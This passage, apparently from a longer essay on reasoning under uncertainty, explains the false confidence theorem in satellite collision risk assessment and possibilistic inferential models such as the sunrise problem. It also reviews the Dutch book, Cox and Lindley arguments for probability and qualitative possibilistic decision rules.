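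NASA's analysts did not take the numbers at face value, and treated any probability above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often this threshold would detect a head-on collision. The detection rate for a threshold t is roughly

1 − 2t(S/R)².

The detection rate is 91.2% when the tracking error S is ten times the satellites' combined radius R, and 64.8% when it is twenty times R. Above a ratio of 33.74 the rate is zero, because even an estimated direct hit gives a probability below the threshold. For satellites with a combined radius of 5 m, the threshold detects no collisions unless the tracking error is below about 170 m. NASA now uses a threshold of 10⁻⁴, which by the same formula gives detection rates of 98% and 92% at ratios of ten and twenty, and zero above about 71. A lower threshold therefore raises the detection rate, but no single threshold gives the same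 rate for every level of tracking quality.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues define *false confidence* as a method's tendency to give a particular false statement a high probability in a large share of data sets. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution over an unknown θ, provided its density has a finite peak. For any true value of θ, any α between 0 and 1, and any frequency p below 1, there is a set A that doesn't contain θ, but to which the method gives a probability of at least 1 − α in at least a share p of data sets.

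The proof is short:

1. Choose a height h that the peak of the density doesn't exceed in at least a share p of data sets.
2. Take a region B around the true θ with a volume of α/h.
3. In those data sets, the probability of B is at most its volume times the peak density, which is at most (α/h) × h = α.
4. Let A be everything outside B. Since the probabilities of A and B add up to 1, A has a probability of at least 1 − α. But A is false, because θ lies in B.

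For example, suppose a table is exactly 100 cm long and we measure it with a standard error of 1 cm. With a flat prior, the density for the length peaks at about 0.4 per centimetre. The interval from 99.94 cm to 100.06 cm is 0.12 cm wide, so its probability can't exceed about 5%. The false statement that the length lies outside this interval therefore gets a probability of at least 95%, whatever the measurement. More measurements would make us more certain of the length, but the theorem would still apply to a narrower interval.

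The proof depends on additivity. With poor data, it seems reasonable to have little confidence that a collision will occur, but since P(no collision) = 1 − P(collision), we must then have high confidence that it won't. A necessity measure is not additive, so it can assign 0 to both statements.

### Is the low probability a mistake?

A Bayesian can reply that a low probability of collision is correct when we know little, because few close approaches end in a collision. If the true relative positions in many close approaches are spread evenly, as the flat prior assumes, about one in a thousand of the approaches with a computed probability of 0.001 will end in a collision, however good or bad the tracking is. The probabilities are therefore calibrated, but when tracking is poor, every approach that does end in a collision will also have been given a low probability.

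This reply and Balch's criticism concern different frequencies. The Bayesian asks how often approaches with the same computed probability end in collision. Balch and colleagues ask how often the method raises an alarm when there is a collision course. A method can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, just as Ben, the doctor who gave all ten patients a 0.5 chance of recovery, was calibrated but did not identify who would recover.

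The defence also depends on the prior matching the actual spread of close approaches. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up collision probabilities may not give the long-run frequency of collisions, because the calculation relies on a questionable hidden assumption.

Another objection is that the theorem guarantees false confidence only for statements that exclude a very small region around the truth. Nobody would ask whether the table's length lies outside 99.94 to 100.06 cm without a reason to care about that interval. Balch and colleagues agree that analysts must check in each application whether the affected statements matter. They do matter for satellites, because a collision corresponds to a small region of the possible relative positions.

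Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, gives an example where the statement excludes more than a tiny region. A straight line with an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.1 crosses zero at −3. Martin simulated 1,000 sets of 25 noisy points around this line and analysed them with a standard Bayesian prior. The analysis often gave a high probability to the false statement that the line crosses zero to the right of −1. The theorem doesn't identify which statements of practical interest are at risk, but Martin conjectures that false confidence tends to arise when a statement concerns a non-linear function of the unknowns, such as the ratio of intercept to slope here or the distance between two satellites.

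The Bayesian can also say that a collision probability of 0.002% may be high enough to justify moving the satellite. If a collision would cost 100,000 times as much as a manoeuvre that would prevent it, the manoeuvre is worthwhile at any probability above 0.001%. With very poor tracking, though, the manoeuvre may not reduce the risk, because an operator who knows the other object's position only to within kilometres can't tell whether moving by 100 m would avoid a collision or cause one. It may be better to pay for more tracking data, and a Bayesian can calculate whether the data are worth the cost.

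### A confidence distribution for the miss distance

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agreed that the Bayesian calculation was misleading, but thought that a different probability distribution would solve the problem. They worked directly with the *miss distance*, the true distance between the satellites when they are closest. Their confidence that it is at most d is

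C(d) = the frequency with which satellites that pass at distance d would give an estimate larger than the observed one.

In one of their examples, the estimated distance is 5, the tracking error is 2.5 and the combined radius is 2. Satellites that pass at exactly 2 would give an estimate above 5 in about 22% of cases, so the confidence in a collision is 0.22. The Bayesian probability of a collision is only about 0.05. The true distance is 1.99, so the satellites are going to collide.

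Cunen and colleagues simulated 100,000 data sets for each of several levels of noise, again with a true distance of 1.99. As the noise increased, the Bayesian method assigned more and more confidence to a miss. Their own method assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only about 5% of data sets at every level of noise.

Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) conceded in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that this works for one-sided statements such as "the distance is at most 2", which are what satellite operators need. It doesn't work for every statement. They simulated satellites that pass at a distance of 2 and calculated the confidence in the false statement that the distance is at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. This confidence was often close to 1. A confidence distribution therefore can't be used to answer every question about the distance, although its form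 suggests that it can, and a question about another quantity needs a new distribution.

They also showed how to turn the confidence distribution into a possibility distribution:

π(d) = 1 − |2C(d) − 1|.

This possibility distribution equals 1 at the median of the confidence distribution and falls on both sides. In the example above, C(2) is 0.22, so a distance of 2 has a possibility of 0.44. Smaller distances have lower possibilities, so a collision also has a possibility of 0.44, and a miss has a necessity of 0.56. When they repeated their simulation with the possibility distribution, the false two-sided statement usually had little support.

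### How operators treat poor tracking data

Operators have known about dilution for years. Hejduk, Snow and Newman wrote in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, on behalf of NASA's programme, that the probability of collision has a known deficiency and can give a false sense of safety. The latest edition of NASA's collision-avoidance handbook (NASA, 2026) says operators have to assess the risk of each close approach because the accuracy of catalogued orbits varies. It advises against using the simplest public orbit data, which are too inaccurate for the calculation.

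Operators usually respond to poor data by waiting for better data. According to *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024), they typically learn of a close approach seven to ten days ahead, when errors are large and the probability is low. As the errors shrink, the probability usually rises to a peak and then drops sharply, but it stays high if the satellites are on a collision course. Operators therefore try to delay the decision as long as they can. Satellite owners can also help by providing better data, and Eutelsat (2026) lists regular sharing of good predicted orbits as a best practice.

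If the data are still poor when the operator has to decide, NASA presumes a miss. It recommends a manoeuvre only if there is good evidence of a possible collision, which currently means a probability above 1 in 10,000. Hejduk and Snow argue that this is consistent with the risk that operators already accept from untracked objects. One model of low Earth orbit contains about 300,000 objects large enough to disable a satellite, of which only about 25,000 are tracked.

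Balch and colleagues propose a stricter rule. They draw an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, sized to contain the true position in a known share of cases. An ellipsoid of four standard deviations contains it in 99.9% of cases. The operator moves a satellite whenever the two ellipsoids overlap, allowing for the satellites' own size. If two satellites are going to collide, their ellipsoids can fail to overlap only if at least one doesn't contain its satellite's true position, which happens in at most 0.23% of cases. Hejduk and Snow (2018), in *CA Risk Assessment Approaches*, class this method as "possibilistic" because it depends on whether the data rule out a collision.

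Hejduk and Snow used NASA's records from October 2018 to December 2023 to compare the number of alarms each rule would produce. They also tested an older proposal by the engineer Salvatore Alfano. If the probability is past its peak because of poor data, Alfano would use the peak value instead, so an estimated miss of 50 m with a 200 m error would count as 1.5% in the earlier example. For a decision half a day before the closest approach, the alarms per satellite per year were:

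| Rule | Orbits at 600–800 km | Orbits at 350–500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| Additional alarms from using the peak probability | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Overlap at three standard deviations | 75 | 248 |

They considered the additional alarms from Alfano's rule manageable, but thought most operators could not or would not respond to so many overlaps. The test used a two-dimensional approximation to the ellipsoids, with three standard deviations rather than four. The wider, four-standard-deviation ellipsoids would overlap even more often.

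Elkantassi and colleagues, in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, found a similar drawback when they tested a p-value for collision on about 76,000 close approaches from NASA's records. They proved that the computed probability of collision is never higher than this p-value. The probability flagged 315 approaches and the p-value flagged 11,576 when both had a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Raising the p-value's threshold to 0.1 cut its alarms to 5,246, but it then missed 79 of the 315. None of the approaches ended in a collision, so we can't tell from these data which extra alarms were worth having.

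Hejduk and Snow suggest comparing rules by their effect on a satellite's lifetime risk. If a satellite would have a 4 in 10,000 chance of hitting a tracked object over its lifetime, a rule that detects 90% of collision courses would cut this to 4 in 100,000. Operators can then weigh the reduction against the number of manoeuvres the rule requires. This approach accounts for both the detection rate, which concerns Balch, and the rarity of collisions, which the Bayesian emphasises.

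### Building a possibilistic inferential model

The ellipsoids give only two verdicts, overlap or no overlap. A *possibilistic inferential model* gives a degree of possibility to every value of the unknown. The construction that Martin describes has three steps:

1. For each possible value θ, calculate its relative likelihood R(x, θ), meaning its likelihood for the observed data x as a share of the highest one.
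2. Let π(θ) be the probability, if θ is true, of getting data whose relative likelihood for θ is as low as the observed one or lower. This is the p-value for θ.
3. Let the possibility of a hypothesis be the highest π among the values it includes.

The value with the highest likelihood always has π = 1.

Suppose we observe ten trials and want to know the possibility that each has a 0.9 chance of success. The calculation ranks the results we could have observed by how well they fit 0.9:

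| Successes in ten trials | Probability if the chance is 0.9 | Relative likelihood of 0.9 | π(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.387 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.194 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 6 or fewer | 0.013 | 0.04 or less | 0.013 or less |

If all ten trials succeed, the results that fit 0.9 no better than this one does are ten successes, and seven or fewer. Their total probability is 0.349 + 0.057 + 0.013, so π(0.9) is 0.42.

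The table also shows why the method has a guaranteed error rate. If the chance really is 0.9, then π(0.9) is 0.07 or less only when there are seven successes or fewer, which happens 7% of the time. In general, the data sets that give the true θ a possibility of at most α are the ones that fit it worst. Take the best-fitting data set among them. By definition, its π is the total probability of all data sets that fit no better, which includes the whole group. Since that π is at most α, the group has a total probability of at most α. So

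the true value gets a possibility of α or less with a frequency of at most α.

Statisticians in this field call this property *validity*. It extends to every true hypothesis, because such a hypothesis includes the true θ, so its possibility is at least π(θ). It also limits false confidence. If a hypothesis is false, its negation is true, so the false hypothesis has a necessity of at least 1 − α no more than a fraction α of the time.

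For satellites with the same tracking error in every direction, this construction gives a simple formula. If the estimated distance D is greater than R, the possibility of a collision is

Π(collision) = exp(−(D − R)²/2S²),

and otherwise it is 1. With R = 10 m and D = 50 m, as before, the results are:

| Tracking error S | Probability of collision | Possibility of collision | Necessity of a miss |
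|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 35 m | 1.5% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 200 m | 0.12% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1,600 m | 0.002% | Over 0.99 | Under 0.01 |

The possibility of a collision rises steadily as the tracking gets worse, and the necessity of a miss falls towards 0. An operator who moves the satellite whenever the possibility of a collision exceeds 0.001 will fail to act on at most one in a thousand collision courses, whatever the tracking error. With an error of 200 m, however, the operator has to move the satellite whenever the estimated miss distance is less than about 750 m.

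### The sunrise problem

Laplace calculated the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen on every one of n mornings. He started with a uniform distribution over the unknown chance θ, like the Bayesian with the new coin, and got (n + 1)/(n + 2). He counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. He added that anyone who understood the causes of day and night would be far more confident.

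Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) apply the possibilistic method to this problem in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model*. After ten sunrises in ten days, a chance of exactly 1 fits the data best, so it has a possibility of 1. Values of 0.963 and above also have a possibility of 1, because no other result would fit them better than ten sunrises. A chance of 0.9 has a possibility of 0.42, and 0.7 has 0.03. Values from 0.733 to 1 have a possibility above 0.05, so they form a 95% confidence interval.

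The hypothesis that the sun is certain to rise therefore has a possibility of 1 but a necessity of 0. Under Laplace's uniform prior, it has a probability of 0 after any number of sunrises, because it picks out a single point on the continuous scale of possible chances. The hypothesis that the chance of sunrise is above 0.9 has a necessity of 0.58 and, under Laplace's prior, a probability of 0.69.

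Martin and colleagues also use the philosopher Karl Popper's objection to learning from experience by probability alone. Suppose we observe swans only in Raleigh. "All swans are white" and "all swans are black except those in Raleigh, which are white" both predict the white swans we see. Seeing them can raise the probabilities of both hypotheses, but the ratio between those probabilities stays the same as in the prior. In the possibilistic model, both hypotheses keep a possibility of 1 and neither gains any necessity over the other. This avoids a preference that comes only from the prior, but we still don't know which hypothesis to believe.

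To get a single number for tomorrow's sunrise, Martin and colleagues add a decision rule. For each estimate a and each level s from 0 to 1, they take the largest squared error (θ − a)² among the values of θ with a possibility above s. They average these errors over all levels and choose the a with the lowest average. After ten sunrises, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Formula | After ten sunrises |
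|---|---|---|
| Highest likelihood | 1 | 1 |
| Laplace's uniform prior | (n + 1)/(n + 2) | 0.917 |
| Jeffreys's prior | (n + ½)/(n + 1) | 0.955 |
| Possibilistic model | Found numerically | About 0.94 |

The statistician Harold Jeffreys's prior puts more weight near 0 and 1. After two sunrises, the possibilistic estimate is 0.75, the same as Laplace's, and after more than two it is higher. Like the Bayesian estimates, it never reaches 1.

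Martin and colleagues consider their answer better because it doesn't require choosing between two priors that are both meant to express ignorance. They acknowledge that the numerical differences are small. Their estimate still depends on using squared error, and validity applies to the degrees of possibility, not to the 0.94.

### What the guarantee depends on

Validity holds only if the statistical model is right. In the sunrise problem, the model assumes θ is the same every day and the days are independent. For satellites, Balch and colleagues assume unbiased errors with a bell-shaped distribution, and note that this can fail if the operator has little data or predicts too far ahead. Hejduk and Snow add that bad tracking or unexpected space weather can make the true error larger than the reported one. If the true error is twice S, the rule that should miss at most 0.1% of head-on collision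 courses can miss about 18%.

The degrees of possibility also depend on data that we could have observed but didn't. When we calculated a possibility of 0.34 that a coin is fair after seven heads and three tails, we assumed that we had planned ten tosses. If we had planned to stop at the third tail, the set of possible results would be different, and the possibility would be 0.21. The relative likelihood is the same under both plans, and so is the answer a Bayesian gets by using the same prior for both.

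Jeffreys objected that methods of this kind can reject a true hypothesis because it failed to predict results that never happened. Martin and colleagues reply that we can't reliably judge whether data conflict with a hypothesis without considering what else the hypothesis would have led us to expect. Someone given only the ten results, and not the plan behind them, can't do the basic calculation, although Martin and colleagues point to extensions for such cases.

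Validity alone doesn't make a method useful, since giving every hypothesis a possibility of 1 is valid. Raner (2026), in *Efficient inferential models and their fiducial connections*, compares valid methods by the average area under π, which is smaller when the method rules out more. In one example with five observations, the method based on relative likelihood had an area 8.7% larger than the smallest achievable, and another valid method had an area about 60% larger than the smallest achievable.

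The basic construction also assumes that we know nothing about θ before seeing the data. For satellites, this means ignoring the information the Bayesian relies on about how rarely close approaches end in collisions. Martin and colleagues call the assumption "quite unrealistic", because we should build on what we already know. Some methods start from a possibility distribution that expresses partial prior knowledge, but Martin and colleagues are still developing them.

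## Does rationality require degrees of belief to be probabilities?

The possibilistic methods for satellites and sunrises don't follow the addition rule, and many philosophers and statisticians think a rational person must follow it. De Finetti argued that people whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led into bets they are sure to lose. The physicist Richard Cox argued that any sensible way of combining beliefs is probability on some scale. In 1982 Lindley argued that degrees of belief that aren't probabilities are needlessly inaccurate. All three arguments assume that one number per event expresses everything that matters about someone's uncertainty, and possibilists deny this.

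### Dutch books

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. De Finetti's argument has three premises:

- For every event, a person has a single price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs.
- She accepts any combination of bets at these prices.
- Prices that expose her to a sure loss are irrational.

It follows that rational prices obey the rules of probability. Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that her prices are 30 cents for A, 20 cents for B and 60 cents for "A or B". A bookmaker sells her the ticket on "A or B" for 60 cents and buys the other two from her for a total of 50 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses 10 cents. If her price for "A or B" were below 50 cents, the bookmaker would reverse the bets.

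Degrees of possibility can lead to a sure loss when used as prices of this kind. For the coin that nobody has tossed, heads and tails each have a possibility of 1, so someone who treats these as fair prices pays $2 for the two tickets and gets back $1. Both outcomes have a necessity of 0, so if she used degrees of necessity instead, she would give both tickets away and then have to pay out $1. Hunter (2013) used de Finetti's argument against fuzzy logic and other alternatives to probability in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, a 1980s paper that was put online much later.

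The possibilist rejects the first premise. Martin remarks that it is easy to overlook, and that it suits someone with perfect information better than someone who doesn't know which of several dice is about to be rolled. He takes N(A) as the highest price at which a person would buy a ticket on A, and Π(A) as the lowest price at which she would sell one. With the causes of the rocket failure, her prices are:

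| Cause | Possibility | Buys for at most | Sells for at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 1 | 50 cents | $1 |
| Pump | 0.5 | Nothing | 50 cents |
| Software | 0.2 | Nothing | 20 cents |

If a bookmaker sells her all three tickets, she pays 50 cents and receives a dollar. If the bookmaker buys all three from her, she receives $1.70 and pays out a dollar.

No combination of bets at these prices can guarantee a loss. Take a world w with a possibility of 1, such as the one in which the valve failed. If she paid anything for a ticket on A, then N(A) is above 0, so every world outside A has a possibility below 1. World w therefore lies in A, and the ticket pays a dollar if w is actual. If she sold a ticket on A and w lies in A, then Π(A) is 1, so she received at least the dollar she owes. If w lies outside A, she owes nothing. None of her bets loses money in w, so no set of them loses money in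 every world. Martin credits the general result to Walley, and the condition that some world has a possibility of 1 to Troffaes and de Cooman. If the highest possibility of any world were 0.9, she would sell a ticket on a certain event for 90 cents and lose 10 cents.

With these prices, she can miss a sure gain. Suppose someone offers her tickets on heads and tails for 40 cents each. She refuses both if she considers them one at a time, although together they cost 80 cents and are certain to pay a dollar. To avoid this, she has to evaluate the tickets together. If she has to name a single price for each ticket, de Finetti's argument applies to her too, which is why Smets's gamblers convert their beliefs into probabilities before they bet.

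### Cox's theorem

Cox wanted to derive the rules of probability in 1946 without relying on bets or frequencies. Cheeseman later called the result the "strongest argument" for using standard probability theory. Let Bel(V|U) be someone's degree of belief in V given U. Cox's premises are roughly these:

- Degrees of belief are real numbers.
- Bel(not V|U) depends only on Bel(V|U).
- Bel(V and V′|U) depends only on Bel(V|U) and Bel(V′|V and U).
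- The functions that describe these two relationships are smooth.

According to the third premise, someone's degree of belief that it will rain both today and tomorrow depends only on her degree of belief that it will rain today and her degree of belief that it will rain tomorrow if it rains today. Cox concluded that degrees of belief must be probabilities on some scale. For example, someone who always writes down the square of a probability, such as 0.25 for heads, satisfies the premises, and taking square roots recovers the probabilities.

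Dubois and Prade find the third premise sensible but reject the second. Possibility measures violate it because the possibility of an event doesn't determine the possibility of its negation. In the example of Hans's breakfast, "at most six eggs" and "at least four eggs" both have a possibility of 1, but their negations have possibilities of 0.4 and 1. Dubois and Prade find it unsurprising that Cox arrived at probability, since his premise rules out the distinction between possibility and certainty from the start. The premise is reasonable if belief is a balance of evidence, because evidence for a statement then counts against its negation. It is less reasonable if belief measures how much evidence there is for a statement, because both a statement and its negation can lack evidence.

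Cox's result also depends on his smoothness premise. Dubois and Prade gave an example of degrees of belief that satisfy the second and third premises but aren't probabilities on any scale. Their example uses the minimum for "and" and 1 − x for "not". The smoothness premise excludes the minimum because its graph has a kink where the two degrees are equal. Dubois and Prade call this premise purely technical and say that common sense doesn't support it.

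Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, a paper first published in 1999, found a more serious gap. His example has 12 worlds in four groups of three. Each world has a weight, and almost all the degrees of belief are shares of weight, as in ordinary probability:

| Group | Relative weights | First world, given the first two | First two worlds, given the group | First world, given the group |
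|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

The third premise requires a function that calculates the last column from the previous two. For probabilities, this function is multiplication, which would make the last entry 3/19. Halpern lowers that entry by a tiny amount, δ/19, and proves that a smooth function can still fit all the degrees in the example.

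But no change of scale turns these degrees into probabilities. If the new values were probabilities, they would have to multiply. Groups 1 and 3 would then make the new value of 3/19 equal to the product of the new values of 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Groups 2 and 4 would make the new value of (3 − δ)/19 equal to the same product. Two different degrees of belief would then have the same probability, so the new scale would lose the distinction between them.

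The example weakens Cox's argument but gives little support to possibility theory. Its degrees of belief satisfy the premise about negation, and they even add over mutually exclusive events.

*Cox's Theorem Revisited* considers two ways to repair the theorem. One is to assume that the events are so varied that any three degrees between 0 and 1 occur, at least approximately, in a chain of nested events, which requires infinitely many worlds. The other is to add imaginary coin tosses to a finite problem until it has enough events, and to require the premises to hold for those as well. Halpern also corrects his earlier claim that Cox had overlooked the gap. Cox had assumed that the function for "and" behaves consistently for all numbers, including those that aren't anyone's degree of belief.

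Halpern considers all these extra assumptions strong and arguably unnatural. Every version he knew of also excludes beliefs with finitely many grades, so the theorem doesn't apply to someone who distinguishes only between "excluded", "doubtful" and "open". *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) mentions later variants by Knuth and Skilling that apply to finite problems.

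### Penalties for inaccuracy

Lindley's 1982 argument replaces bets with penalties. A forecaster gives an event a degree x, and a *score function* f charges her f(x, 1) if the event occurs and f(x, 0) if it doesn't. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out the premises:

- The forecaster's total penalty is the sum of her penalties for the separate events.
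- Her degrees are irrational if other degrees would have a total penalty that is never higher and is lower in at least one world.
- One degree is the only rational choice for events that are certain to occur, and a lower degree is the only rational choice for events that are certain not to.
- The score function is smooth, with some further technical conditions.

De Finetti had already given an argument of this kind with squared penalties. A degree of belief x gets a penalty of (1 − x)² if the event occurs and x² if it doesn't. If heads and tails both get a degree of 1, the total penalty is 1 whichever way the coin lands. If both get 0.5, the total is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is lower.

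Lindley allowed many other score functions. The best degrees are then not always probabilities, but this formula converts them into probabilities:

P(x) = f′(x, 0) / (f′(x, 0) − f′(x, 1)),

where f′ is the rate at which the penalty changes with x. With squared penalties, P(x) = x. With fourth powers in place of squares, P(x) = x³/(x³ + (1 − x)³). A forecaster who thinks three outcomes equally probable then has the lowest expected penalty if she gives each one a degree of about 0.44. Her degrees add up to 1.33, but the formula converts each of them into 1/3.

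Degrees of possibility fail even this weaker test. With any of Lindley's score functions, the formula converts the degree for certain truth into a probability of 1, so if heads and tails both have a possibility of 1, they would both have a probability of 1. Lindley concluded that possibility measures were irrational, and returned to scoring rules in his 1987 defence of probability.

Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, replied that many non-additive measures pass Lindley's test. For example, a measure can combine the degrees a and b of exclusive events into (aᵖ + bᵖ)^(1/p), up to a limit of 1. With degrees of 0.5 and 0.2, this gives 0.7 if p is 1, about 0.54 if p is 2 and about 0.501 if p is 5. As p increases, the result approaches the larger of the two degrees, 0.5.

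Goodman and colleagues concede that the maximum rule itself fails the test. Their approximation also requires every world to have a degree below 1, but possibility theory requires at least one world to have a degree of 1. A measure that gives one world a degree of 1 can pass only if it gives all the others 0. Their stronger objection is to Lindley's first premise. They construct examples in which the total penalty isn't a sum and rational degrees of belief can't be converted into probabilities.

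A possibilist can also object to applying such penalties to degrees of possibility at all. A possibility of 1 for heads means only that nothing known rules out heads, so tails would not show that the degree was wrong. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) makes a related point about weather forecasting, where the standard scores are designed for probabilities that add up to 1. The possibilist still needs a score that penalises forecasts that rule nothing out. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, offers a general method for scoring forecasts that consist of a set of probability measures, and the upper-probability reading treats a possibility distribution as such a set.

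Some critics reject the whole approach. The book chapter *Scoring rules* argues that no proof of this kind can show that probabilities are necessary, because its premises always implicitly assume probability. Molinari mentions a different criticism, that a belief should be supported by evidence as well as accurate. For the untossed coin, 0.5 is the safest answer under squared penalties, but someone who gives it has no evidence that the coin is fair.

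### Choosing an act

Whatever form beliefs take, people have to act on them. Expected utility multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds up the products. Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposed a rule in 1995 that uses degrees of possibility instead, and also described an optimistic counterpart. If u is the utility of an act's result in a given state, on a scale from 0 to 1, the two rules are:

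- Pessimistic value = the minimum over all states of max(1 − π, u)
- Optimistic value = the maximum over all states of min(π, u)

In the pessimistic rule, 1 − π measures how far we can dismiss a state, so a bad result in an implausible state barely lowers an act's value. In the optimistic rule, a good result counts only to the degree that its state is possible.

Suppose the engineer has to choose between replacing the rocket's valve and overhauling all three parts less thoroughly:

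| | Valve failed | Pump failed | Software failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Utility of replacing the valve | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Utility of the overhaul | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

To find an act's pessimistic value, we take the larger of 1 − π and u in each state, then the smallest of the results. Replacing the valve gives 1, 0.5 and 0.8, so its value is 0.5. The overhaul gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so its value is 0.6. To find the optimistic value, we take the smaller of π and u in each state, then the largest of the results. Replacing the valve gives 1, 0.3 and 0.2, so its value is 1. The overhaul gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, so its value is 0.6.

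| Rule | Replace the valve | Overhaul | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.65 | 0.59 | Replace the valve |
| Pessimistic | 0.5 | 0.6 | Overhaul |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.6 | Replace the valve |

If every state has a possibility of 1, the pessimistic rule compares acts by their worst results, as the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for decisions under ignorance, and the optimistic rule compares them by their best results. *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (2013) extends the rules to plans with several steps and prefers the pessimistic rule because it gives some guarantee against a completely unsatisfactory outcome.

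The possibilistic rules use only the outcome in the decisive state. The pump determines the pessimistic value of replacing the valve, so if that repair also fixed the software completely, its expected utility would rise from 0.65 to 0.79 but its pessimistic value would still be 0.5. Improving a repair in one state without making it worse in the others can therefore leave its value unchanged. *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2012) looks for more discriminating criteria.

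The rules also need a common scale for plausibility and utility, because they compare 1 − π with u. If we lower the pump's possibility from 0.5 to 0.3, the three causes stay in the same order, but the pessimistic value of replacing the valve rises to 0.7 and the decision reverses. So besides ranking the causes by plausibility and, separately, the results by how good they are, the engineer has to judge whether a pump failure is more implausible than the overhaul's result is good, which is an odd comparison. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, a paper from the late 1990s, call the common scale a strong assumption, though they say that classical utility theory also makes it. An attempt to do without it led to methods that were either indecisive or very risky.

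Expected utility avoids these problems but needs numbers the engineer may not have. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the overhaul would be better, with an expected utility of 0.60 against 0.58. An engineer without good records may be unable to say whether the valve's probability is 0.4 or 0.5. The pessimistic choice stays the same if we relabel the degrees but keep their order on the common scale.

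But the pessimistic rule doesn't suit every reading of possibility. If the degrees are upper probabilities, replacing the valve has at least as high an expected utility as the overhaul under every probability measure they allow, and usually a higher one, yet the pessimistic rule chooses the overhaul. Someone who reads possibilities this way and has numerical utilities can instead compare the lowest expected utility of each option across those measures, which is 0.65 for the valve and 0.56 for the overhaul. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin credit the axioms for rules of this type to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. The minimum and maximum rules are better suited to people who can only rank their degrees.

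### What the axioms require

The statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility its best-known justification in 1954. In his framework, an act assigns a result to every state of the world, and we observe only how a person ranks acts. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, then there is a probability measure and a utility function such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The proof requires infinitely many states.

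Dubois and colleagues give similar theorems for the possibilistic rules with finitely many states. They keep Savage's axiom that the person can rank all acts consistently, and his requirement that she prefers some result to another. They also assume that improving an act's result in some states never makes the act worse. Each rule then has its own characteristic axiom:

- Pessimistic rule: if g and h are both better than f, then so is the act that gives the worse of their two results in every state.
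- Optimistic rule: if f is better than both g and h, then it is also better than the act that gives the better of their two results in every state.

Each theorem also needs a weaker form of the other rule's axiom, which applies when one of the combined acts has the same result in every state. Anyone whose choices satisfy a theorem's axioms ranks acts by the corresponding rule, for some possibility distribution and some utilities on a common scale. An observer can check someone's choices against the axioms, so *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* describes the approach as making possibility theory testable.

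The pessimistic axiom is unreasonable when the chances are known. Suppose a machine draws one of three balls at random. Ticket g wins on ball 1 or 2, ticket h wins on ball 2 or 3, and ticket f wins if a fair coin lands heads. Most people would prefer g and h, which each win with probability 2/3, to f. A ticket that gives the worse of g's and h's results wins only on ball 2, with probability 1/3, so most people would prefer f to it. These preferences break the axiom. Someone who gives every outcome a possibility of 1 and uses the pessimistic rule satisfies the axiom, but only by treating all these tickets as equally good.

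Dubois and colleagues give an example of the opposite conflict, in which expected utility violates even the weaker form of the axiom. Act f has a utility of 3 with probability 0.93 and 100 otherwise, which gives an expected utility of 9.79. Act g has a utility of 1,000 with probability 0.93 and 2 otherwise, so it is far better. A guaranteed 10 is also better than f. But if we cap g's results at 10, its expected utility falls to 9.44, below that of f. A probabilist would see nothing wrong with this, because the cap removes almost everything that made g attractive.

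The possibilistic rules violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two acts have the same results in some states, those results shouldn't affect which act someone prefers. Suppose two repairs have utilities of 0.9 and 0.6 if the valve failed, and both have a utility of 0.1 if the pump or software did. Both repairs have a pessimistic value of 0.5, so the engineer is indifferent. If the shared utility were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the pessimistic values would be 0.9 and 0.6, and she would prefer the first repair. Allais in 1953 and Ellsberg in 1961 described choices in which people systematically depart from expected utility, and Dubois and colleagues attribute some of these to caution. These departures cast doubt on expected utility as a description of how people choose, but they don't show whether people should follow it.

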